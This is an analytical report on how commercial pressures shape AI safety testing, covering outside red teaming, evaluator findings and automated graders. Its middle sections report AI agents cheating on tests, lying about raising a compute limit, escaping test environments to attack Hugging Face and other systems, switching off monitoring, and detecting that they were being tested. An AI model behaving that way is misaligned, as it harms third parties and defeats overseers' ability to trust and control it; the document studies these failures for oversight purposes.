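Medicine has much better data on how a sponsor's interest affects a test. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with other studies. They wrote the review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, for Cochrane, a network that pools medical research by set methods. Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

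The sponsored studies looked no worse than the others on most of the usual checks of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. They were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. The bias probably came from decisions that the usual checks don't catch. For example, a sponsor can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, and every number in the published paper can still be correct.

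AI developers make the same kinds of decision under fewer constraints than drug companies, which generally have to register their trials and give regulators detailed data before a drug goes on sale. But the 27 percent figure can't be applied to AI. Companies may sponsor trials of products that they have good reason to think will work, which would produce some of the gap without any bias. The review's evidence is also weakest on harms, which are the focus of AI safety tests. Only four papers compared findings on harms, and their combined result was too imprecise to show whether sponsored studies were a third less likely than others to report favourable findings or almost three times as likely. An equivalent review for AI would need many pairs of tests of the same model, one by the developer and one by an outsider.

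Aircraft certification is organised more like AI testing. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check and approve parts of a design on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS acted on faulty sensor readings and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to present the aircraft as very similar to the previous model.

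In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and Boeing judged that a response that slow could be catastrophic. Employees with delegated authority knew about the result but did not tell the FAA. When Boeing surveyed employees with this authority in 2016, 39 percent of those who replied said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

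In-house AI testing is fairly similar, since the people doing the checks also work for the company that wants the approval, and their findings can stay inside it. AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had, because no American agency has to certify a general-purpose model before release. Their mistakes may also be harder to trace, because bad advice from a chatbot may never come to light, whereas a plane crash leaves wreckage and starts an investigation. The Boeing case also involved more than honest bias, as the company agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion over a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA. The size of that payment casts doubt on relying on liability to make companies careful, because even a company that would have to pay for much of the damage from a disaster will test too little if its staff believe the disaster won't happen.

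### Reputation, staff and the courts

Several pressures push developers towards more testing, mostly by raising the share of a harm that they would bear. One is the embarrassment of falling short of a standard they have set in public. Karnofsky helped to devise the first safety policies of this kind in 2023, on the theory that companies would work hard to avoid that embarrassment. He thinks this worked for jailbreaks. To keep its promise, Anthropic built much stronger protection against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons than it otherwise would have. The work needed people from all over the company, many of whom had other priorities. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth the effort, but it shows that a commercial developer can put a lot of work into safety when it has made a public promise.

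Staff can also apply pressure by objecting, resigning or going public. In an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised them a way to report suspected violations anonymously. But staff don't always prevail, as a dispute over OpenAI's handling of one user suggests. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, six of them at a school. OpenAI had closed the shooter's first ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations about armed violence, but had not told the police. Families and others suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for doing so.

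Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reported that in November OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss the 41 lawsuits over the shooting. OpenAI argued, among other things, that it had no duty to warn the police and that the law on defective products does not apply because ChatGPT is a dynamic online service, not a tangible product. If courts accept arguments like these, developers will be liable for less of the harm their models do and will gain less from further testing.

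Other cases could raise that share. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). A month later, plaintiffs including the consumer organisation Public Citizen sued five developers together, seeking court orders about the companies' conduct (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

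On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over how it tests its models. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state is right, commercial interest affected how safely OpenAI ran its tests as well as what it concluded from them.

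No court has ruled on any of this. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the 80 cases are OpenAI's own count, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An OpenAI spokesperson complained that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

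The fines at stake look small. California wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the fines would total $400,000, less than a hundredth of the $50 million cost of delay in the invented example. A court might count differently, for instance by the number of customers misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation.

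### When developers report bad news about themselves

Developers do publish findings that hurt them. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, which committed the company to extra security and invited scrutiny. But customers can also take such a rating as a sign that the model is extremely capable, so it isn't purely bad news for the company. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, which is harder to see as advertising. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems hacked into places they weren't authorized to access.

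Some of these reports came only after outsiders had noticed the problem. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face days later, when Hugging Face told it. KPBS adds that the figure of more than 80 incidents is higher than any OpenAI had disclosed publicly. Nobody can tell from the published problems how many remain unpublished.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that in-house tests can stop a launch. In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision came about two months after the Hugging Face attack, at a time when another incident would have harmed the company far more than usual.

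## How developers hire outside testers, and what the testers have found

Developers hire outside testers partly to counter the pressures on their own staff. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) says that outside red teamers can find new risks, attack a model's protections and supply specialist knowledge. It adds that independent experts reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest". They can only partly do so, because OpenAI chooses the testers, the version of the model they test and the form in which they report.

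### A red-teaming campaign, step by step

Developers start a testing campaign by choosing which fields to cover. OpenAI's staff ask who might be harmed, what kind of harm it would be, and who or what would cause it, then look for people who know the subject. In law and medicine, for instance, they want to know whether a model invents citations. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For its image generator DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading pictures and bias.

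Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI's internal teams generally set the first priorities, because they have seen early results and know how the company built the model. Outside testers can then narrow or widen the list, and may add a risk that nobody at OpenAI had thought of.

Some of the testers are individuals. In an open call for a standing network of red teamers, OpenAI (2023) listed 26 fields, from chemistry to child safety, and did not require technical skill or experience with AI. It wanted people without conflicts of interest, although OpenAI itself would pay them. Some would work as little as five to ten hours a year. In that time, a lawyer might catch a bad answer about evictions but could hardly check the model's answers across housing law. OpenAI can also use academic groups and companies that specialize in red teaming.

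The developer next chooses which versions of the model to have tested, since testing only one will miss something. An early version without protections shows what the model itself can do, while the developer can still change its training. But early versions are harder to use and may not show the model's full ability, and the results can be out of date by launch. A nearly finished version shows which attacks still get past the protections. The released product gives the most realistic test, since it includes measures such as banning accounts, but by then the public is already using it.

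OpenAI then gives the testers instructions and an interface. If it is looking for unknown risks, it lets them explore freely. For a more structured test, it may specify the field, the kind of attacker to imagine and how to present findings. The interface also affects what testers find. An API, which gives software direct access to the model, lets them send prompts automatically, while the ordinary app shows them what users will see. A rating platform can show several answers side by side, with set questions about each. Testers usually record the prompt, the answer, the type of harm, and how serious they think it is and why.

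Finally, OpenAI's staff sort through the findings. They check whether a company rule already covers each example. If none does, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. If outsiders and the company disagree about what is safe, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge they may, the company decides.

Staff also turn some findings into tests that they can easily repeat on later models. DALL-E 3's red teamers found gaps in its protections against misleading images, sexual content and pictures of self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on theirs. It also used GPT-4 to check whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused or rewrote the bad ones. A few hours of a tester's work can stay useful for years this way, although the generated prompts will tend to resemble the old attacks and may miss an unexpected new one.

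Some findings are abilities that aren't harmful in themselves. For example, GPT-4's testers noticed that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns data into a string of letters and digits. OpenAI then built evaluations to test whether GPT-4 could encrypt a message that another model could read.

Unlike automated testing, red teaming by outside testers is slow and expensive, exposes people to disturbing material, and gives some testers early knowledge of a product, which they might use in their own research or business. Ahmad and colleagues also say that red teaming needs thresholds that someone outside specifies. Hired testers can't set these thresholds on their own, because they don't decide what happens after they report a problem.

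### Evaluation, method review and expert probing

Developers also hire outsiders for work other than red teaming, and in November 2025 OpenAI named three forms of it. One is independent evaluation, in which an outside organisation uses its own methods to reach its own conclusion about a particular ability or risk. For GPT-5, these evaluations covered long unsupervised tasks, deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work. This form gives outsiders the best chance of contradicting the developer, because they produce their own results.

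The gpt-oss review was a methodology review, in which outsiders depend on the developer's data because they don't repeat its experiments.

OpenAI's list also includes subject-matter expert probing. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it had a panel of experts work through their own biology scenarios with helpful-only models. The experts scored how much the models would help an expert like themselves and how much they would help a novice. The novice scores are weaker evidence, because experts have to guess what it is like to lack their knowledge. A trial with real novices would give stronger evidence but take far longer.

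### Who tests whom

In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, published a post called *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. The title was fair at the time, but it is no longer true of OpenAI. By late 2025 a Future of Life Institute survey had listed nine outside testers for GPT-5 alone. The table's 2025 rows come from that survey, and its 2026 rows come mostly from the developers' system cards.

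| Developer and models | Outside testers | Risks covered | Were results published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5 (2025) | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Pattern Labs (now Irregular), Gray Swan, FAR.AI, Microsoft's red team, the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI | Autonomy, sabotage, deception, biology, chemistry, hacking, jailbreaks, psychological and social harm | Yes, in OpenAI's summaries; METR also published a full report |
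| OpenAI: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra (2026) | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, four unnamed firms | Hacking, biology, long software tasks, deception, staying within limits, jailbreaks | Yes, in system cards; METR and Irregular also published their own accounts |
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Deception, self-preservation, awareness of being tested | Yes, in Anthropic's summary |
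| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 (2026) | METR, UK AI Security Institute | AI research ability, hacking | Yes, in system cards |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Unnamed civil society groups and companies | Autonomy, hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harm to society | In part; Google's own staff wrote the reports |
| Meta: Llama 4 (2025) | None mentioned | None mentioned | No |
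| xAI: Grok 4 (2025) | Unnamed | Not stated | Testers may publish after a review by xAI |

The 2026 rows each combine several models, so any one model may not have gone through all the tests listed. CAISI is included because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card has sections on CAISI's biology and hacking evaluations. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other testers in OpenAI's row tested Astra. Among Anthropic's models, METR examined Fable 5, and the UK institute tested Opus 5's hacking skill.

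The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are a year old and may no longer be accurate. The newer rows also predate some recent models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon among that month's releases.

Naming outside testers matters because a named organisation can publicly object if the developer misreports its work. Google did not name the outside groups that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The groups chose their own methods, but Google's experts then rated how serious the outputs were and wrote up the results, so the groups had little control over the conclusion. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in a 2025 survey that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. Later that year it reported that it had commissioned pre-release outside testing for Grok 4, but did not name the testers.

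METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and the UK institute have all tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. This lets them compare the companies, but if METR's tasks miss something important, they may miss it at both. METR's role at Anthropic has grown. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's researchers access like that of employees, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

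CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI and tried on roughly 30 leading models. Scale's head of policy argued that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely distributed ones. He was promoting his company's product, but Astra's results support his argument. Astra got a perfect score on a public hacking test, but OpenAI suspects the score was too high because the model had already learned about old security flaws. In one task, it failed with the flaw it was supposed to use, then succeeded with a different one it recalled.

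### Findings that led to a fix

In 2022, outside red teamers found that they could get sexually explicit pictures from DALL-E by asking for things that only looked like the forbidden content. In response, OpenAI strengthened its protections before releasing the system.

The best-known case involves GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model that could listen and speak. During outside red teaming, the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice when it answered. This was a malfunction, since the model was supposed to use preset voices, and voice imitation could also help people commit fraud or impersonate others. OpenAI added protections and built evaluations that detect when the model departs from its assigned voice. OpenAI also used the testers' recordings, which covered a range of voices and accents, to help check whether the model worked equally well for different speakers.

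People didn't need specialist training to notice this problem. It came up because many people talked to the model without a fixed script, which is a good argument for open-ended testing alongside specialist testing. The account comes from OpenAI, though, which has an incentive to highlight problems it solved.

In more recent cases it is harder to tell whether the fix worked. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI had to deal with a weakness in the model's protections against misuse for hacking. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that its own outside red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK institute could not properly test the final configuration, and concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.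 That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI had hired outsiders to check, though unlike the UK institute they answered to OpenAI.

A similar gap appeared in October, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, disclosed flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

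Some fixes are for flaws in other companies' products. While Irregular, an AI security company, was testing Astra, the model found previously unknown security flaws in widely used software and in mobile phones. Irregular is reporting these flaws to the products' makers so that the makers can fix them.

### Findings that developers published without a clear fix

Outside testers can raise concerns before a release without changing much, as happened with OpenAI's o3. According to the Future of Life Institute survey, METR tested the model for autonomy and reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating), and Apollo Research tested it for scheming and deception. METR found that o3 cheated on some tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that timed its work. Apollo found that the model sometimes raised a limit on computing credits after being told not to, then denied it. OpenAI published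 summaries of this work and released o3 in April 2025.

Fourteen months later, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. The model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task, and on another it used its practice submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR wanted to estimate how long a task Sol could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, but the estimate depended heavily on how it counted the cheating. METR also cautioned that the prompts in a test setup can affect how often a model cheats.

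OpenAI released Sol, and then in July the company's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on difficult hacking problems. METR's finding could not have predicted that attack, but it concerned the same tendency to target the systems around a test when the task is too hard. OpenAI says it built an evaluation of this behaviour after the Hugging Face attack, although outsiders had been describing this sort of cheating since o3. The evaluation adds a tempting shortcut that the model is not supposed to use. At its highest effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4 percent of runs.

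Astra did much better on OpenAI's test and never attacked the shortcut. The UK institute then found attacks that OpenAI's test had not. It placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges with no real system within reach. In these challenges, earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. It did so in two of 500 runs when the rules excluded the internet more explicitly.

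This is probably the clearest recent example of what a second tester adds. Both tests checked whether Astra would stay within its limits when it was stuck, and a developer with only the first result might have thought the problem solved. In the UK institute's test, however, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the institute's result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. The institute was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the card. It also found that up to 80 percent of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated hacking tasks, which would make it harder to monitor the model by reading them.

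OpenAI published these results the day it released Astra. The release included monitoring that can stop a conversation when Astra seems to go beyond what the user asked. This monitoring grew out of a system OpenAI already used internally, so the institute's finding doesn't seem to have prompted it.

In a simulated research job that Apollo used as a test, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. However, in 41 to 51 percent of Apollo's samples, depending on how much effort it put in, Astra stated in its reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rate of bad behaviour was not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI deserves credit for printing that conclusion beside the favourable result.

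### When the developer's own testers found more

It would be wrong to assume that outsiders always reach the harsher verdict. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges against real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its defences in place. (Sol had solved 14 percent of the challenges labelled easy and 17 percent of those labelled hard, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty need some caution.)

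OpenAI's definition of Critical is about hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts ran longer tests in which Astra could direct up to 64 helper agents, and the model broke into a web browser and an operating system. The browser attack took 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections and another 12 against the official release. OpenAI would have had a weaker case for its Critical rating if it had relied on Irregular's tests alone.

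Jailbreak tests showed a similar pattern. Four private firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks, which the company says it has addressed. Its staff could see the model's reasoning and the safeguard rules, and part of the search used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time. The two results may reflect different standards for what counts as a jailbreak, but the contrast suggests that outside firms' failure to find one is fairly weak evidence of safety when the company can search harder than they can.

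### Rivals as testers

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some protections relaxed. They published the results that August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models or better. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with harmful requests from simulated users. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in its tests of whether models invent facts, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Neither company concluded that its own models were simply better, which is some evidence against the fear that companies will always exaggerate a rival's faults.

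But the models were already public, so the exchange could not have stopped a launch. Each company also wrote its tests while developing its own models, which may have made the tests easier for those models. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which came out shortly before the results, had improved on sycophancy, invented facts and misuse. OpenAI would have been working on those problems anyway, so we can't credit the exchange with much of the improvement.

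A government institute can compare different companies' models without competing in the market. On the UK institute's hardest hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a gap within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored only around 50 percent, so the skill had jumped at two companies at about the same time, which a developer testing only its own models could not have shown.

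### Outside tests that reached real companies

Hiring outsiders can also create new dangers. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the live systems of three real organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and that the earliest happened in April.

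Anthropic blamed the incidents on a misunderstanding with Irregular, its partner for these tests, that left the test systems connected to the internet. Three incidents amount to about one in 47,000 runs, but developers now run so many tests that a rare mistake can still harm companies that never agreed to take part. When a developer shares the work with a contractor, each may assume that the other has checked the connection. Keeping the work in-house doesn't remove the risk, since OpenAI was running its own tests when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

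Outside testers and developers have since become more careful. Irregular reported that it tested Astra without access to the public internet. In November, Anthropic said it had tightened its evaluation rules and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). These precautions make the tests safer for everyone else, but they may also make them less informative, because testers must either do without the internet or imitate it, and models like Astra increasingly suspect an imitation.

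## Why risks in specialist fields are hard for a general-purpose developer to foresee

Most of the outside testers described so far looked for dangers that developers had already identified, such as hacking and biological weapons. People also use the same models to plan diets, draft leases and check whether two medicines are safe together. A domain-specific risk is a harm that arises in one such field and requires knowledge of that field to foresee or recognise. Even a developer under no commercial pressure could miss many of these risks, because most people with that knowledge work elsewhere.

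### Why the knowledge is scattered

Customers decide what a general-purpose model is for, often after its release. The maker of an insulin pump, by contrast, knows what the pump is for and who will wear it, so it can list the likely failures, such as a blocked tube or a flat battery, and test for each. Patients may still do unexpected things with a pump, but the maker's list starts out nearly complete. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) accepts that people will use general-purpose systems in unanticipated ways, and a developer can't plan tests for uses it hasn't anticipated.

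Practitioners also know how things go wrong in their field. A pharmacist knows which drug names people confuse, and a housing lawyer knows which missed deadline loses a case. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the example of a chemistry tester, who may need to know alternative notations for a compound to find a way around a model's protections.

A wrong answer can also look right to people outside the field. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that experienced examiners who read AI answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam worried that the models' "deceptive fluency" could fool inexperienced lawyers. An AI researcher with no legal training would presumably be even easier to fool.

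Finally, the harm may depend on the workplace, language or law where the model is used. A wrong dose is less dangerous in a hospital where a pharmacist checks every prescription than at home, and correct advice about overtime pay in one country may be wrong in another. Adan and colleagues distinguish a test's technical adequacy, meaning its rigour and scale, from its contextual validity, meaning whether it fits the setting it is supposed to inform. A rigorous, large-scale test can still provide little information about how a model would perform in a clinic that works in Kiswahili.

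The weakest of the four points is that customers choose the uses, because a developer can guess without a doctor's help that people will ask a chatbot about medicine. The developer more often fails to foresee a particular mistake within a familiar field. It could still find such mistakes by reading enough conversations if its staff recognised them, so the argument depends heavily on how often non-specialists fail to notice a wrong answer.

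### How many conversations it takes to find a rare failure

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 500 conversations in some field, and conversations in that field make up 1 percent of all use. Suppose also that specialists always recognise the failure, while non-specialists recognise it one time in five.

If each conversation has a chance p of revealing the failure to the person reading it, the chance that none of n conversations reveals it is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the chance of finding the failure to reach 95 percent, n has to be about 3/p.

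| Who reads what | Chance that one conversation reveals the failure | Conversations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, conversations in their field | 1 in 500 | About 1,500 |
| Specialists, random conversations from all use | 1 in 50,000 | About 150,000 |
| Non-specialists, random conversations from all use | 1 in 250,000 | About 750,000 |

A team of non-specialists who read 50,000 random conversations would have an 82 percent chance of missing the dangerous advice, yet a model that had a million conversations a day would give that advice in about 20 of them.

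The same formula gives the "rule of three", which applies when a test finds no failures. If n random conversations contain no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. A specialist who finds no failures in 1,500 conversations in the field can therefore rule out a rate above about 1 in 500. Non-specialists who find none in the same 1,500 can only rule out a rate above about 1 in 100, because they miss four out of five failures. The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common mistakes in safety arguments.

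The calculation underestimates specialists, who don't have to read conversations at random. One who knows where models tend to go wrong might find the failure in an afternoon. But the rule of three doesn't apply to a targeted search, and OpenAI says that red teaming on its own can't measure how likely a model is to produce harmful content. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations include the situation that triggers the failure, which makes it too optimistic for all testers. If nobody writes a question about that situation, p is zero and no number of tests will reveal the failure.

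### Hiring specialists and watching users

A developer can move from the bottom row of the table to the top by hiring specialists. The Frontier Model Forum says this gives developers the knowledge they need without "large standing teams across every possible risk domain".

But hiring specialists helps only once someone has thought of their field. OpenAI says its choice of fields can draw on expected uses, past problems with its content rules and events such as elections, all of which it already knows about or expects. The specialists it hires may also have little say in what the test covers. A dermatologist hired to write questions about rashes might never be asked about the letters to insurers that patients ask the model to write. Asking specialists what to test before testing begins would help.

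Specialists are also scarce and hard to retain. OpenAI concedes that any one organisation would struggle to hire world-class experts in every subject relevant to AI safety. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested models on business executives' decisions, warns that extending such a test to newer models becomes impractical as the organisers lose access to the original experts. A new panel would give different results, which the organisers would have to check against the old ones.

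Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models reason better in sophisticated fields, people will need more knowledge to judge how risky the models' answers are. A student may be able to spot a crude mistake, but catching a subtle one might take a senior consultant, who has less time to spare.

Developers have an advantage over specialists because they can see how people use a model in every field. Anthropic, for example, could compare how often Claude flattered users across different subjects. Usage data can also reveal a field that nobody had listed. If thousands of people ask about tenancy deposits, the developer can hire a housing lawyer.

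Usage data are less useful for recognising harm, because a user who gets a plausible wrong answer may thank the model and leave, and the damage happens weeks later where the developer can't see it. This monitoring also starts only once people are using the model.

### Automated graders

Reading 750,000 conversations would take people years, but software can do it quickly. Developers can have one model write the test questions and another, often called an LLM judge, grade the answers. This works fairly well for everyday subjects. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research in which strong judges agreed with people on general chat more than 80 percent of the time.

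In specialist fields, an AI model used to judge answers may be no better than a layperson at recognising a bad one. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to pick the better of two chatbot answers to each of 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. It agreed with the dietitians 64 percent of the time and with the psychologists 60 percent of the time; guessing would give about 50 percent. It agreed with laypeople 80 percent of the time in both fields. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four points and lowered its agreement with laypeople by four.

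The experts agreed with one another only 75 and 72 percent of the time, so GPT-4 was closer to them than the raw figures suggest. Its explanations are more worrying, because GPT-4 often overlooked harmful or inaccurate advice and tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one. The experts objected to harmful answers, including one that gave a user a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms.

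Judges newer than GPT-4 can also be too generous. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded a chatbot's answers to students' questions about policy. Its average score for correctness was 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 2, while human raters averaged 1.24. The two agreed only slightly better than chance on individual answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) suggests a reason, which is that most responses look strong when a judge has no correct answer to compare them against.

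Paying for a better judge may not help if the judge lacks the facts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a chatbot that was asked what adding a second floor to a house costs and had to answer from three passages it had looked up. It replied that the passages didn't include the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed to a price range in the first one. In a larger test with three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of at least ten, the worst judge with the source material did better than the best judge without it. Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho, but they report that most of their numerical predictions failed. In a specialist field, some of the source material is practitioners' unwritten knowledge, so nobody can paste it into a prompt.

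Automated grading does much better where the right answers are written down. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an automated judge that graded answers about Korean statutes against official answers agreed with human graders 88.3 percent of the time. It wrongly failed 10.8 percent of answers, some because they were more specific than the official answer, and wrongly passed only about 0.9 percent. If a judge made errors at similar rates on the 1,500 invented conversations, a specialist would have about 160 false alarms to read, plus whichever of the three or so real failures it caught. That would save a great deal of work, but somebody has to write the official answers first, so the method covers only questions that a specialist has already thought to ask. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that judges also inherit any gaps in those answers.

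AI judges can also identify a flaw but underestimate how much it matters. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), one answer to a Thai bar exam question left out the section of the law that decided the case. An examiner gave it 1 point for that reason. GPT-5.4 Pro identified the omission but described the reasoning as sound and gave the answer 5.5. Claude and Gemini gave similar scores. However, the answer also received scores of 7 and 8, apparently from two other examiners, so a developer that hires a single specialist can't be sure of getting the right verdict either.

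Using several judges doesn't solve the problem when they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 cases on the medical test HealthBench in which one automated judge was wrong. Three other judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8 percent of the time, about twice the rate expected if their errors were unrelated.

Specialists can correct a biased judge by grading a random sample of the same answers, but this saves them only limited time. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that the correction makes each expert grade worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) expert grades used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. If the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right, then ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then at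 best halve the number of expert grades needed to measure the model's score with the same precision.

This limit is very hard to escape when failures are rare. The model in the invented example is right in 499 of 500 conversations, so the limit holds unless the judge agrees with specialists more than 99.8 percent of the time. The limit also applies to crowdworkers who stand in for experts. A judge is probably best used as a filter that picks out suspicious answers for specialists to read. The limit doesn't apply to that use, but the filter still can't find failures that the judge doesn't recognise.

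### What a hospital or bank can test

An organisation that uses a model may be better placed to foresee these risks than the developer or a hired specialist. A hospital knows its patients, its forms and the local law, and it can list its uses of the model much as the pump maker can. It may also learn what happened after the conversation, for instance when a patient returns with a complication. OpenAI argues that companies building on its models should do their own red teaming for their field, because their design decisions can change how safe the system is.

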